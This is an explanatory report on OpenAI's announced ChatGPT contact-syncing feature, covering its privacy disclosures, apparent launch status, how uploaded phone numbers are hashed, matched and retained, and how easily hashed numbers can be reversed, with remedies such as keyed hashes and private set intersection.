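# Contact syncing in ChatGPT: how it works, what it reveals and how to decide about it

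## What OpenAI announced in February 2026

In February 2026 OpenAI announced contact syncing for ChatGPT, a feature that messaging apps and social networks have offered for years. Users can choose to upload the phone numbers in their address book. OpenAI then compares those numbers with the ones attached to its accounts and tells users which of their contacts have an account.

This report calls the user who turns the feature on the uploader. The uploader's address book will usually also hold the numbers of non-users, people who have no OpenAI account and have not agreed to anything. Their inclusion is a large part of why a fairly ordinary friend-finder made the news. OpenAI has called the same feature "syncing" contacts in its email to users, "connecting" them in its privacy policies and "importing" them on its help pages.

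### Why apps read address books

A service that connects people is not much use to someone who can't find anybody on it. New users mostly don't know their friends' usernames, but their phones already hold a list of people they know. Phone numbers are good for looking people up because people keep the same one for years and many services already ask for it at sign-up. So the app asks for permission to read the address book and looks up the contacts itself. The company also gains, since a user who finds friends on a service has a reason to stay.

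Contact syncing is about as old as smartphone apps, and people have been irritated by it for about as long. In the comments on Slashdot's *Your Friends Could Be Sharing Your Phone Number with ChatGPT* (2026), one reader recalled Aurora Feint, an early iPhone puzzle game that sent players' address books to the developer's server without telling them, in order to find other players. Another said LinkedIn had emailed them every week from March 2017 to August 2019 asking for access to their contacts.

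OpenAI compares hashes of phone numbers instead of the numbers themselves. A hash is a fixed-length code that a computer calculates from data using a set method, so the same input always gives the same code. A simple method would be to treat the phone number as one large whole number, divide it by 97 and keep the remainder. Real methods are more complicated.

Suppose Ana has two contacts, Ben on 555-0142 and Carla on 555-0199. Dividing 5,550,142 by 97 leaves a remainder of 93, and dividing 5,550,199 by 97 leaves 53, so Ana's address book becomes the codes 93 and 53. The service has already done the same calculation on the numbers for its own accounts and got 93 and 68. It then compares the two lists, which is called matching. The code 93 is on both, so Ana learns that Ben has an account. Carla's 53 has no match yet, but if the service keeps that code and Carla signs up next month, her new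 account will also produce 53, and the service can tell Ana.

With only 97 possible codes, a great many phone numbers would share each one. A real hash function has so many possible codes that two different numbers practically never collide, and nobody can get from the code back to the number by simply reversing the arithmetic. (How much secrecy that buys for something as guessable as a phone number is another matter.)

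### The email, the policies and the help pages

OpenAI announced contact syncing in an email to its users with the subject line "Updates to OpenAI's Privacy Policy". Botcrawl's *OpenAI Privacy Policy Email Confirms ChatGPT Ads and New Features* reproduces the whole text. In the two sentences about contacts, OpenAI wrote that "You can now choose to sync your contacts" to see who else uses its services, and that "This is completely optional." As Botcrawl pointed out, this left practical questions open, such as which fields of a contact OpenAI uploads and whether it keeps anything about people who are not its users.

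In the same email, OpenAI told users that ads might appear on the Free and Go plans, and that it predicts users' ages to apply safeguards for teenagers. It also pointed them to fuller explanations of how long it keeps data and its legal bases for processing it, and to new details on products such as the Atlas browser and the Sora 2 video model.

OpenAI added a paragraph headed "Contact Data" to the policies themselves. It says that "if you choose to connect your device contacts", OpenAI will upload information from your address book to check which contacts use its services, and will tell you if any of the others sign up later. This makes syncing ongoing, though someone who read only the email might have expected a single lookup. The policies' list of purposes includes both uses.

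OpenAI's *Korea privacy policy* has the same paragraph, and so does its European policy, where OpenAI also has to give its legal grounds. The paragraph was an addition in Europe, too. Help Net Security's *OpenAI updates Europe privacy policy, adding new data categories* lists contact data among the additions to the policy, which replaced OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2024), dated 4 November 2024.

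Most of the detail is on two help pages. OpenAI (2026) wrote one of them for people who do not use its services, and is more open there about how the system works. It says it "may process your phone number" if someone who has that number saved chooses to upload their contacts, that it turns the numbers into hashes, and that it checks "on an ongoing basis" whether any of them match existing accounts. It also says it does not receive names or email addresses.

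On the other page, a help page, OpenAI (2026) gives users much the same explanation in plainer words and adds that a match may lead to a suggestion to follow the account. It also says, "We only use phone numbers." The policies are more formal and broader, allowing OpenAI to upload "information from your device address books" without naming the fields. The two do not contradict each other, but the limit to phone numbers appears only on the help page.

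### When it happened

OpenAI's earliest dated document about contact syncing is its help page for non-users, dated 6 February 2026. OpenAI was evidently preparing its new privacy policy that week, because *U.S. State Privacy Laws* (2026), its companion page listing the states whose laws require extra disclosures in the policy, is dated 2 February. *OpenAI's February 2026 Privacy Policy*, a blog analysis by Wigington Intelligence, dates the US policy itself to 9 February. That fits with OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), which give the same date for the start of the ads test.

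By 11 February, the Indonesian news site VOI was quoting OpenAI on non-users. On 10 March, ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks companies' terms, captured the contact clause in the version of the policy for the rest of the world. So OpenAI made the announcement around 9 February, though the exact dates of the email and the European version are less certain.

The help page for users was last updated on 27 April 2026, but some form of it was probably online from the start. PCMag's report, which Slashdot excerpted on 14 February, mentioned that users can revoke access in their device's settings, advice that appears on the page for users but not on the one for non-users.

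### Whether OpenAI released it

"You can now" is how a company talks about something it has launched. The evidence that OpenAI launched anything is surprisingly thin.

Reporters covered the announcement from documents. PCMag noted, in a passage reproduced in beSpacific's *Watch Out*, that OpenAI had shared no images of the feature and had not explained what it would let users do. Kim wrote in *ChatGPT Introduces Contact Sync for Friend Discovery*, for the Moldovan outlet Logos Press, that nobody had yet seen the interface.

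No entry in OpenAI's release notes from late August 2025 to 30 October 2026 mentions syncing, importing or connecting a phone's contacts, or finding friends, although OpenAI records very small changes there. In 2026, for example, it noted that the Android keyboard now opens by itself after a user attaches a file, and that it was retiring a preset personality called "Nerdy".

A few other entries describe features that could be confused with contact syncing, but none of these features checks the numbers in an address book against OpenAI accounts. On 7 May OpenAI announced "trusted contact", which lets an adult name one person whom ChatGPT may alert if there are signs of a serious risk of suicide. On 28 August it let people connect several Google accounts at once, including Google Contacts, for ChatGPT to use when answering questions. On 29 September it introduced profiles that users can make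 public and share by link.

As of early December 2026, there is no public evidence that contact syncing has reached ordinary ChatGPT users in any app or country. No screenshot, user's description of the sync screen, or list of supported phones or countries has turned up. OpenAI might have tested the feature on a small group without mentioning it in the release notes. It might also have put it somewhere other than ChatGPT, since the policies apply to "our Services", which at the time included the Sora video app, and the ChatGPT release notes would not necessarily cover a change there. The policies for the US, Europe and Korea all include the contact syncing paragraph, so OpenAI has made legal provision for the feature in those places, but this does not show that OpenAI has switched it on.

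At the end of November, Deccan Chronicle's *ChatGPT May Soon Read Contacts, Make Calls And Control Music on Android* (2026) reported on text strings in version 1.2026.328 of the Android app. Kowalski (2026), in *ChatGPT for Android Test Code Points to Calls, Texts and Screen Reading*, credits the discovery to the site Android Authority. The strings point to an assistant that could place calls, read texts and see the screen, which would need contacts to know whom to call. This use of contacts has nothing to do with finding friends, though the news can look like the missing launch. If anything, the report that the app may "soon" read contacts weakly suggests that the Android version had not been doing so already.

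OpenAI has not withdrawn the feature either. The paragraph on contacts remains in the latest versions of OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026), revised on 24 August, and *US privacy policy* (2026), revised on 10 September, and the help pages still describe how the feature works. The paragraph does not seem to have been overlooked, since OpenAI left it word for word as it was while updating other parts of both policies. The *US privacy policy* (2026) of 18 May and the *Europe privacy policy* (2026) of 4 June both opened by naming ChatGPT and Sora as the company's tools. By the late-summer versions, OpenAI had removed Sora from that opening and, in the US policy, replaced a mention of the Atlas browser with "the in-app browser".

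As of December 2026, OpenAI's help page for users names Group Chats as the only service where people can find friends through contact syncing. Group Chats is being phased out, and nobody has been able to start or join a new one since 9 July 2026. OpenAI may have another use for contact syncing in mind, or it may not have updated the page.

### The first reactions

Most of the early coverage focused on non-users. PCMag's headline warned readers that their friends might be sharing their number with ChatGPT. VOI and Kim also pointed out that a person's number can end up with OpenAI even if they decline to sync, because whoever has saved the number decides whether to share it. This matches OpenAI's own page. PCMag also discussed the feature's purpose, linking it to reports going back to April 2025 that OpenAI was building a social network and suggesting, more modestly, that syncing might make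 it easier to invite people to group chats.

The argument on Slashdot, a technology site with a mostly technical readership, ran to about fifty comments and included both sides, though it was not a survey of public opinion. Some commenters thought it obvious that no sane person gives any app their contacts. One assumed that OpenAI would collect notes and company names along with the numbers, but OpenAI denies this on its help pages.

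Others saw no problem. They pointed out that for most of a century, telephone companies printed names, numbers and home addresses in books and left copies in every house and phone booth. One argued that a number is an identifier like a name, and that people need a reliable way to refuse unwanted calls, since keeping the number secret was never realistic. Another wasn't worried about the number and found it much stranger that OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to be a social platform at all.

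Commenters replied that people could pay to keep their numbers out of the phone book, and some did. A friend who passed on an unlisted number shared only that number, not a whole address book. The phone book also listed a town's residents without showing who knew whom.

The last reply is the strongest. The directory comparison is a good answer to the fear that a company will learn someone's phone number, which many companies usually have already. It is a much weaker answer to the worry about connections. The commenter who likened numbers to names partly conceded this, allowing that a number can become private information once someone combines it with other facts. Uploading an address book combines them in this way, since OpenAI acknowledges that it associates the coded numbers with the user who uploaded them. Phone books also never showed readers which of their acquaintances had an account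 with a particular company, which is the purpose of contact syncing.

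## What happens to a phone number after syncing

The main evidence of how contact syncing works is OpenAI's own account, in its policies and two help pages, because nobody outside the company has described the feature in use. That account covers most of what happens to a phone number but omits some details a careful user would want.

Suppose Ana, the uploader from the earlier example, now has 300 contacts, with one phone number each. Ben and 89 others have OpenAI accounts with those numbers attached. Carla, who has no account, is one of the remaining 210.

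### Permission

Ana has to agree twice, once to OpenAI's feature and once to a prompt from her phone, because iPhones and Android phones require the user's permission before an app can read the address book. OpenAI has not published the consent screen for the feature, so it is unclear how much Ana would learn from it about what happens to the numbers. OpenAI also hasn't said whether syncing works if she shares only some of her contacts, which recent versions of iOS allow. A few minutes of using the feature would answer both questions.

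Some evidence from the app stores suggests that the phone apps did not have the feature in the first half of 2026. In June, Apple's *ChatGPT* page in the App Store listed "Contact Info" among the data the app may collect. That is Apple's term for the user's own details, such as a name or phone number. OpenAI had not declared "Contacts", Apple's separate category for address books. Developers must supply this information when they submit an app or an update, according to Apple's *App privacy details on the App Store*.

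MixRank's *ChatGPT* listing from April reproduces the iPhone app's explanations for requesting access to the camera, microphone, photos, location and health data. It has none for contacts, and iOS does not let an app read the whole address book without one. Appaloosa Scout's *ChatGPT* page copies OpenAI's declaration to Google Play as it stood in May, which covered 11 kinds of data, including phone numbers but not contacts. Third parties can miss things and developers can be slow to update their declarations, but all three listings are consistent with the release notes, which mention no launch.

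### Reading the address book

Once Ana agrees, the app can usually read much more than phone numbers. An address book entry may include email addresses, a birthday and a home address, and the app's code determines which of these leave the phone.

OpenAI says on its help pages that it takes only phone numbers from contacts. On the page for non-users, it says that it doesn't store names or full address books, and also that it doesn't receive names or email addresses. The second statement is stronger, because a company could receive names, use them briefly and delete them, and still truthfully say that it doesn't store them. OpenAI also tells users that it doesn't upload names, which rules out the same possibility.

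OpenAI doesn't specify any contact fields in its policies, so it could arguably start collecting names without changing those policies, though it would have to rewrite the help pages.

The narrower promise is technically plausible, because the feature can work without names. Ana's phone already stores Ben's name next to his number, so the app could label the match on the phone itself, or OpenAI could show Ana the name Ben chose for his account. A security researcher could check the promise by filling a test phone with invented contacts, turning on syncing and inspecting what the app sends.

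### Upload and hashing

People save phone numbers in different formats. Ana may have Ben's number without a country code and Carla's with brackets and spaces, while OpenAI probably stores its users' numbers in full international form. A hash function gives a different code for each format of the same number, so some software first has to put all 300 numbers into the same format. OpenAI doesn't mention this step. If the software guesses a country code wrongly, Ana will miss a friend or, occasionally, match a stranger.

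It is also unclear whether Ana's phone or OpenAI's server hashes the numbers. On the page for users, OpenAI writes that phone numbers "are sent to OpenAI and converted into a coded format". If those steps are in order, OpenAI receives readable numbers and then hashes them, but the wording of a help page may not be that precise. On the page for non-users, OpenAI says only that it converts the numbers, not where.

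Another statement makes it more likely that OpenAI hashes the numbers on its servers. On both pages, OpenAI says it deletes "contact lists" from the user's device after matching, which can't sensibly mean that it wipes the contacts from Ana's phone. OpenAI also says it may keep the hashes, so if the phone sent only hashes, it is hard to see what list would be left to delete. The natural explanation is that OpenAI's servers briefly hold a list of 300 readable numbers.

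If the hashing happens on the server, Ana has to trust OpenAI to delete the readable numbers everywhere, including from logs and backups. This isn't a worse design than hashing on the phone, though, because a server can use a secret key that never leaves the company, while a phone would have to use a method that outsiders could copy from the app. How well the codes hide the numbers depends heavily on the hashing method, and OpenAI has not said which one it uses.

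Inspecting the app's traffic would show whether the phone sends the numbers themselves or codes, but only OpenAI or an auditor with access to its systems could confirm what OpenAI deletes afterwards.

### Matching

OpenAI compares Ana's 300 codes with the codes for numbers on its accounts and finds 90 matches. The other 210 people may still use ChatGPT. OpenAI explains in *What does phone verification look like?* that people don't generally need to verify a phone number to open an account or use ChatGPT. Ana's upload can't match someone who signed up with an email address and never gave a number.

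OpenAI has phone numbers from several sources. It requires one from anyone creating their first API key, which lets a developer's software use OpenAI's models, and may ask for one from people who use its coding tool Codex in the desktop app. Some older accounts have numbers because OpenAI once required them at sign-up. People can also sign up with only a phone number, mostly in the 13 countries listed in OpenAI's *Phone only signups*, which include the US, India, Germany and Japan. OpenAI has not said whether it matches contacts against all of these numbers or only those that people use to log in. If it uses all of them, a developer who gave a number years ago to get an API key could appear in Ana's suggestions.

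A match may also lead Ana to an account that doesn't belong to the person she has in mind. OpenAI's *How to change the phone number associated with your account* says that users can't change it. If Ben gets a new number, his account keeps the old one, and Ana will no longer find him once she updates her address book. His phone company may later give the old number to somebody else, whose friends could then see Ben's account as a suggestion. OpenAI acknowledges that recycled numbers cause problems at sign-up.

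People can also verify up to three OpenAI accounts with the same number. If Ben has one account in his own name and another under a pseudonym, a single code could lead Ana to both. OpenAI hasn't said whether it would show her both, one or neither, but two test accounts would be enough to find out.

OpenAI says that it checks for matches "on an ongoing basis". This means at least comparing Ana's stored codes with new accounts as people open them. It could also mean that the app returns to her address book from time to time and uploads the numbers of new contacts, in which case her decision in February would also cover a person she met in October. OpenAI's later alerts need only the stored codes, and its documents don't clearly describe repeated uploads. Adding a contact to the test phone a week after syncing and watching the traffic would show whether the app uploads new numbers.

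### Suggestions and follows

After the matching, OpenAI may suggest that Ana follow the accounts it found, so she could learn that as many as 90 people she knows have accounts. This can happen even if they haven't synced their own contacts. OpenAI doesn't mention a setting that would let them stay out of other people's suggestions, though it hasn't said there is none.

Suppose Ana follows 12 of the 90, including Ben. OpenAI says each of the 12 may receive a notification and an option to follow her back. It describes no notice to the other 78, so Ana can find out that they have accounts without their knowing she looked. OpenAI also describes no notice to Carla and the rest of the 210, and Ana learns only that the sync didn't find them.

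It isn't clear whether Ben's notification would tell him that Ana found him through his phone number, or what Ana could see by following him. OpenAI doesn't say that a match or a follow gives anyone access to another person's conversations. The shareable profiles OpenAI introduced in September 2026 are private by default and leave out conversation titles and content even when public, but OpenAI hasn't said that they are related to following.

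### What OpenAI keeps

After matching, OpenAI deletes the contact list but may keep the hashed numbers. On its help page for users, OpenAI says only that it "may" keep them on its servers to support suggestions and later notifications. It says on the page for non-users that the hashed numbers are "associated with the user who uploaded them".

Ana could have worked this out, since OpenAI can't tell her that Carla has joined unless it keeps a record that Ana had Carla's number. But the plain statement is on the page for people who don't use OpenAI's services, which Ana has less reason to read.

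The upload could therefore leave up to 300 codes in OpenAI's systems, each tied to Ana's account. OpenAI doesn't say that it discards codes that match, or codes that are unlikely ever to match, such as the one for her doctor's landline, which OpenAI wouldn't accept for phone verification. OpenAI says in its European policy that it also processes log data, such as the date and the user's IP address, and device information for contact matching.

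On its page for non-users, OpenAI also writes that contact importing "only takes place for a matter of seconds". That may well be true of the upload and the list of readable numbers, but OpenAI must keep the codes for longer, because it says on the same page that it stores them to match with people who sign up later.

OpenAI gives no retention period for contact data in its European policy, the US policy it issued in May 2026 or its help pages, which is one of the larger gaps in what it discloses. Its general rule is to keep personal data only as long as it needs it to provide its services or for other legitimate business purposes. It does give specific periods in some cases. For example, it deletes Temporary Chats within 30 days, and generally removes data from its systems within 30 days after a user deletes it.

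The general rule doesn't help much here, because the purpose has no natural end. Carla could sign up next week or in 2035, so OpenAI could argue that it still needs her code for as long as Ana has an account. OpenAI could easily set a limit, for example by deleting unmatched codes after a year and asking Ana whether she wants to sync again. It already gives a period for the lists of phone numbers and email addresses that advertisers upload for targeting. According to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Ads Can Target Users by Email, Phone Number and Android ID* (2026), the company told 404 Media that it deletes these lists after processing them, usually within 24 hours. The comparison isn't exact, because OpenAI was talking about the uploaded files and contact syncing has to keep some data to send later alerts, but it shows that OpenAI can state a deletion period when it wants to.

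Deleting an account may not remove every record of its phone number. If Ben permanently deletes his account, OpenAI says it will remove his number from its system after 30 days, with some exceptions, such as accounts it disabled for breaking its rules. OpenAI wrote this to explain when people can reuse a number to sign up, and didn't mention the codes in other people's uploads. Ben's code could therefore remain among Ana's 300, just as Carla's does. If he later opened a new account with the same number, OpenAI might tell Ana that he had joined.

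### When a contact joins later

Suppose Carla signs up with her phone number eight months after Ana's sync. Carla's code now has a match, and OpenAI notifies Ana. Ana does nothing at this stage and may have forgotten that she synced.

This step would probably surprise Carla most, because she never turned on contact syncing and may not know that anyone uploaded her number. If 20 uploaders had saved it, all 20 could get an alert about her new account, including a former boss or partner who never deleted her. OpenAI doesn't say whether it warns Carla when she signs up or lets her prevent the alerts, but checking the sign-up screens after a launch would show whether it does.

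It is less clear whether Ana would get an alert if Carla had used ChatGPT for years with only an email address and then added a phone number to use Codex. OpenAI describes alerts for someone who "later signs up using the same phone number", which might not cover Carla, but the same comparison of codes would find her. If Carla had given up her number, Ana could get an alert about the stranger who has it now.

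### A record of who knows whom

Each stored code records that a particular user had a particular number in their address book. With enough uploads, these records begin to show who knows whom, including people who have never used OpenAI's services.

To see how, add a second uploader, Dan. He and Ana have never met, and neither has the other's number, but both have Carla's. In the earlier example Ben's number became the code 93 and Carla's became 53, so the stored records would include these:

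| Uploader | Stored code |
|---|---|
| Ana | 93 |
| Ana | 53 |
| Dan | 53 |

Anyone who could read this table would see that Ana and Dan have a contact in common, even without knowing whose number became 53. If they could work out the number from the code, they would also know the contact was Carla.

If 20 people with Carla's number upload their contacts, they form 20 × 19 ÷ 2 = 190 pairs of people who share her as a contact. If Carla then opens an account, OpenAI will already have a list of 20 people who probably know her, before she has followed anyone or shared any contacts herself.

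One shared number is weak evidence of a connection between Ana and Dan, since both may have saved the same taxi company. Forty shared numbers would be much stronger evidence that they had worked at the same place or belonged to the same family. The record covers only the address books that people choose to upload, and it doesn't show whether Carla has saved Ana's number in return. If OpenAI takes only phone numbers, as it says, the record also doesn't show whether a number belongs to a sister or a plumber.

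All this assumes that the same number produces the same code for every uploader. OpenAI hasn't confirmed this, but it is the simplest way to run the feature, because one calculation on Carla's new number is then enough to find everyone who had saved it. OpenAI could instead add a different salt, a piece of random data, to each uploader's numbers before hashing them. Carla's number would then produce different codes for Ana and Dan, so the table would no longer connect them, although OpenAI would still know which codes belonged to Ana. OpenAI would also have to run a separate calculation for every uploader each time somebody signed up.

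OpenAI says it uses the data to suggest matched accounts and to tell users when a contact joins later. No source shows it using the data to connect people like Ana and Dan, or to build a profile of Carla before she joins. In its European policy, OpenAI describes its aim a little more broadly, as helping users collaborate with "people you may know", while its help pages refer to people users already know. Social networks often use "people you may know" for suggestions based on shared contacts, but OpenAI may just have worded the policy loosely.

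The European policy also contains the clearest limit on other uses. Its table of data types and purposes lists contact data only under identifying contacts and reporting when they join, not under advertising, research or fraud prevention. The US policy from May is less reassuring because it lists all kinds of data in one column and all purposes in another, without matching them. Both policies allow OpenAI to give personal data to authorities when the law requires it, and to transfer it to a successor if the business changes hands.

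Even in Europe, that limit may not cover what Ana does with her suggestions. OpenAI's definition of usage data includes "the people with whom you interact", and following Ben could well count as an interaction. The same table lists usage data under several broader purposes, including research and, with the user's consent, personalised ads. OpenAI might therefore use the fact that Ana follows Ben for these broader purposes, even if it uses the code for his number only for the narrow one.

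## Checking how much hashing protects a phone number

OpenAI may keep a code for every number in Ana's address book, so her contacts' privacy depends partly on how hard it is to turn a code back into a phone number. Someone who has the codes and knows the method can hash every possible phone number and check which results are on the list, even though they can't reverse the arithmetic directly. When they hash Carla's number, the result will match her code.

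Using a better-known hash function, such as SHA-256, doesn't solve the problem. SHA-256 protects a long random input that nobody could guess, but there are few enough phone numbers that someone could guess them all.

### How long it takes to try them all

In the 2025 study *Hey there! You are using WhatsApp*, Gegenhuber, Frenzel and colleagues worked out which mobile numbers could exist. International rules allow up to 15 digits, but each country uses only certain lengths and opening digits. That left 2.87 billion candidates in the US and 63.17 billion across 245 countries. For comparison, there are about 209 billion possible passwords of eight lower-case letters.

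The security company Specops, in *Do AI GPUs Make Password Cracking Faster?*, gives benchmark speeds for current hardware as of March 2026. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a graphics card for gamers, can calculate 27.68 billion SHA-256 hashes per second. The sums are short:

- US numbers: 2.87 billion ÷ 27.68 billion per second ≈ 0.1 seconds
- All numbers: 63.17 billion ÷ 27.68 billion per second ≈ 2.3 seconds

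Real searches are slower than benchmarks because the software also has to produce the guesses and compare the results. In a 2022 experiment, a search that should have taken 40 seconds took 134. With the same slowdown, the worldwide search would take about 8 seconds. Even at 1% of the benchmark speed, it would take less than four minutes.

If everyone's numbers go through the same calculation, a thief wouldn't have to repeat this for each person. The program can compare each guess with all the stored codes, so one pass recovers Ana's 300 numbers and every other uploader's.

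### The experiments of Hagen and colleagues

Researchers had long known that people could reverse hashed phone numbers, but not how easily. Hagen, Weinert and colleagues measured this in *All the Numbers are US* (2021). They assumed the attacker had the hashes that a messaging service receives, and so could be the company itself, an employee, a thief or a government agency. The researchers listed 118 billion possible mobile numbers and tried three methods of reversing hashes made with SHA-1, an older hash function that Signal, a messaging app known for its privacy, was using at the time.

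The first method was to hash the numbers in advance and store each number next to its code, like a reverse phone book. Looking up a code then took 0.1 milliseconds on average. However, the researchers' machine could fit only 6.8% of the numbers in its 630 GB of memory. A complete table would have taken up 3.3 TB on disk, where lookups are much slower.

The second method was brute force: hashing possible numbers until one matches. It needed no preparation, but going through the whole list took 15.3 hours on two data-centre graphics cards. For a batch of a million codes, that averaged 57 milliseconds per code.

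The third was a rainbow table, which takes up far less space than the reverse phone book but is slower to search. A program hashes a phone number, uses a fixed rule to turn the result into another phone number, and repeats these steps many times. It saves only the first and last numbers in this chain. To look up a code, the program continues the chain from that code until it reaches one of the saved endings. It then rebuilds that chain from its beginning to find the number that produced the code.

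Ordinary rainbow tables mostly cover strings of digits that aren't valid phone numbers. Hagen and colleagues wrote a rule that generates only valid numbers. Their table was 24 GB, small enough to fit on a cheap memory stick, and recovered more than 99.99% of numbers at 52 milliseconds each.

These timings are out of date. In 2022 the same team published a longer version of the work, *Contact Discovery in Mobile Messengers*, in which brute-forcing a batch of 10,000 codes on one gaming card took 37 seconds for SHA-1 and 134 seconds for SHA-256. Most of the improvement came from software, because the earlier program had spent much of its time distributing small pieces of work to the cards. The newer RTX 5090's benchmark speed for SHA-256 is more than nine times that of the card they used.

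The worldwide list of numbers to try has also become shorter. Austria accounted for 93.7 billion of the original 118 billion because Austrian mobile numbers vary so much in length. Gegenhuber and colleagues cut Austria's count to 0.48 billion by keeping only the ranges people seem to use. Their US count is higher than the older one of 0.5 billion, but a current graphics card can hash every number on either US list in a fraction of a second.

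Messaging services have changed less. Signal removed hashed contact matching from its Android app in September 2020, but Hagen and colleagues found in a 2022 survey of privacy policies that six of 11 messengers still used hashing in some form. WhatsApp, one of the six, worked much as OpenAI seems to. It received all of a user's contacts in readable form, then stored non-users' numbers as hashes. According to documents from 2014, it used MD5, an old hash function. An RTX 5090 can compute the MD5 hashes of all 63 billion numbers in about 0.3 seconds. WhatsApp may have changed its method since.

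### What a salt, a slow hash or a secret key would change

Companies that store passwords have the same problem, because people choose passwords that are easy to guess. The standard remedy is to add a different salt to each password before hashing it, so that a thief has to attack each password separately.

This doesn't work for contact matching. Suppose OpenAI adds 10 to Ben's number when Ana uploads it, and 41 to the same number when Ben opens his account. The divide-by-97 method from the earlier example then gives 6 for Ana's upload and 37 for Ben's account. The codes don't match, so Ana doesn't find Ben. A website can check a salted password because the username identifies which salt to use. A number from an address book comes with no username, so the service would have to try every account's salt on every contact. For 100 million accounts and Ana's 300 contacts, that means 30 billion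 calculations.

A service can use one salt for everybody. That keeps matching simple and makes ready-made rainbow tables useless, but anyone who learns the salt can include it in their guesses and search as quickly as before. A separate salt for each uploader is a middle option. Recovering Ana's US numbers would then take about 0.1 seconds on one card, and doing the same for a million uploaders would take about 29 hours. This slows down wholesale copying but gives Ana almost no protection from someone interested in her specifically.

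The second remedy is a deliberately slow hash. If each calculation takes 10 milliseconds, trying 2.87 billion US numbers would take about 332 days on one processor core. But the work is easy to split across cores, and 1,000 of them would finish in about 8 hours. Large companies have far more cores than that, and anyone can rent them.

Graphics cards speed up guessing for slow hashes too, though less than for fast ones. In *RTX 5090 Bcrypt speeds*, a post on the forum of the password-cracking program hashcat, maxdha (2025) reported about 9,900 guesses a second per card against bcrypt, a slow hash, set to 1,024 rounds. At that rate, one card would need a little over three days to search the US numbers. Argon2, a newer design, can slow attackers much more. Hagen and colleagues cite a benchmark of 2.6 Argon2 hashes a second on a graphics card. At that rate, the US search would take 35 years with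 one card, or about 13 days with 1,000. These speeds depend heavily on the settings a company chooses.

A company can't keep making its hash slower indefinitely, because it has to run the hash too. At 10 milliseconds each, hashing Ana's 300 contacts takes only three seconds. But by the time 10 million people have synced address books of that size, the service has done more hashing than a thief needs to try every US number. So if a company has enough computing power to run a slow hash for its users, the company or a rich attacker also has enough to recover their phone numbers by trying every possible one.

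The third remedy is a keyed hash, which mixes a long secret number, the key, into every calculation. Someone who steals the codes but not the key can't test guesses, because they can't calculate the code for any phone number. If the key is long and random, they can't realistically guess it either. The method takes little computation and is probably the best choice for a service that insists on storing codes.

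Hashing with a secret key doesn't protect phone numbers from someone who has the key. The company can still work out every number, as can an employee with access to the key or a thief who steals both the key and the stored codes. A company can reduce this risk by keeping the key in a separate device that calculates codes without revealing the key, and by limiting how many codes it calculates per minute. A government could still order the company to look up a particular number.

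A keyed hash also protects Carla better than Ben. OpenAI has to know the numbers on its accounts in some form. If a thief took account records that listed Ben's readable number beside its code, the thief could easily find that code among Ana's 300 without the key. Carla has no account, so there would be no such record for her.

| Method and attacker | All US numbers | All numbers worldwide |
|---|---|---|
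| SHA-256, one RTX 5090 | 0.1 seconds | 2.3 seconds |
| Bcrypt with 1,024 rounds, one RTX 5090 | 3.4 days | 74 days |
| 10-millisecond hash, one core | 332 days | 20 years |
| 10-millisecond hash, 1,000 cores | 8 hours | 7 days |
| Keyed hash, thief without the key | Not feasible | Not feasible |

The table assumes that all the codes share one salt or have none. OpenAI hasn't said which method it uses, so any row could apply to its codes. Until it does, it's safest to assume that someone who stole the codes could recover the numbers. OpenAI could publish the type of hash and say whether it uses a key without weakening the system, because the security of a good keyed hash depends only on keeping the key secret.

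### Whether hashed numbers are anonymous

In July 2024, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which takes action against companies that deceive consumers, published a blog post titled *No, hashing still doesn't make your data anonymous*. They wrote that companies should not "act or claim as if hashing personal information renders it anonymized".

One reason is the guessing described above. In 2012, Ed Felten, then the FTC's chief technologist, warned that a computer could reverse a hashed Social Security number in less time than it takes to get a cup of coffee. FTC staff wrote that by 2024 it took seconds.

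Their other reason would hold even if nobody could reverse a hash. Because a number's hash stays the same, a company can use it to recognise a person without knowing the number. In its 2015 case against Nomi, a company that tracked shoppers, the FTC alleged that Nomi had hashed the identifiers of people's phones but could still tell one phone from another over time.

The case against the online counselling service BetterHelp is closer to contact syncing. The FTC alleged that BetterHelp sent Facebook hashed email addresses, knowing that Facebook would match them to its users and learn who was seeking counselling. The hashing hid very little from a recipient that already had the same addresses. Similarly, OpenAI already has Ben's number and uses his code to identify him, which it can do even if the code is made with a slow hash or a secret key.

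The post is guidance from staff, and its target is companies that make false claims about anonymity. On its help page for users, OpenAI doesn't call the codes anonymous. (Whether EU law treats them as personal data is a separate question.)

Storing hashes is still better than storing readable numbers, and FTC staff accept part of the argument for it. A hash on its own doesn't make the original number easy to guess. An employee fixing a fault in the database won't see a friend's number by accident, and someone who finds a stray file of hashes may not know how the company made them. Turning hashes back into numbers also takes a deliberate act, which a company can forbid and watch for. But hashing gives little protection against someone who is trying to recover the numbers, unless it uses a key that the attacker doesn't have.

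OpenAI says it collects only phone numbers. If so, a thief who reversed Carla's code would get her number but not the name or note that Ana may have saved with it. The thief might still find her name elsewhere, because many people's numbers are already in leaked databases.

### Matching without revealing the address book

With all these remedies, the company can still work out the numbers. A cryptographic method called private set intersection avoids this. *Hidden Elo* (2026), a paper on private matchmaking, defines it as a way for parties to compare private lists "without revealing any information beyond the intersection". Depending on the version, one or both parties learn which entries they share.

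The earlier example shows how one version works. Ana's phone has the codes 93 for Ben and 53 for Carla. The service has 93 for Ben and 68 for somebody else. Ana's phone picks 3 as its secret number, and the service picks 7. Each will raise codes to the power of its secret number, divide the result by 101 and keep the remainder.

1. Ana's phone raises its codes to the power 3. Ben's 93 becomes 94 and Carla's 53 becomes 3. The phone sends 94 and 3 to the service.
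2. The service raises these to the power 7, which gives 11 and 66, and returns them in the same order.
3. The service also raises its own codes to the power 7. They become 12 and 5, and it sends them to the phone.
4. Ana's phone raises 12 and 5 to the power 3, which gives 11 and 24.
5. The phone now compares 11 and 66 with 11 and 24. The 11 is on both lists, and it came first in the answer to step 2, so Ben has an account.

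The method works because the order of the two powers doesn't matter. Ben's code ends up as 11 whether it goes through 3 and then 7 or the other way round. In a real system the numbers are so large that neither side can work out the other's secret power. The service receives only 94 and 3 from Ana. It could hash every phone number in the world and still not recognise Carla's, because it doesn't know which power Ana's phone applied to the code before sending it.

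Step 3 is the most demanding because the service sends a scrambled version of its entire list of accounts to every phone. With the most efficient methods that Hagen and colleagues knew of in 2022, the first download was about 1 GiB for a service with 268 million users and 8 GiB for one with 2.1 billion. That is only about four bytes per account, but few people would download several gigabytes to find out which of their friends use ChatGPT.

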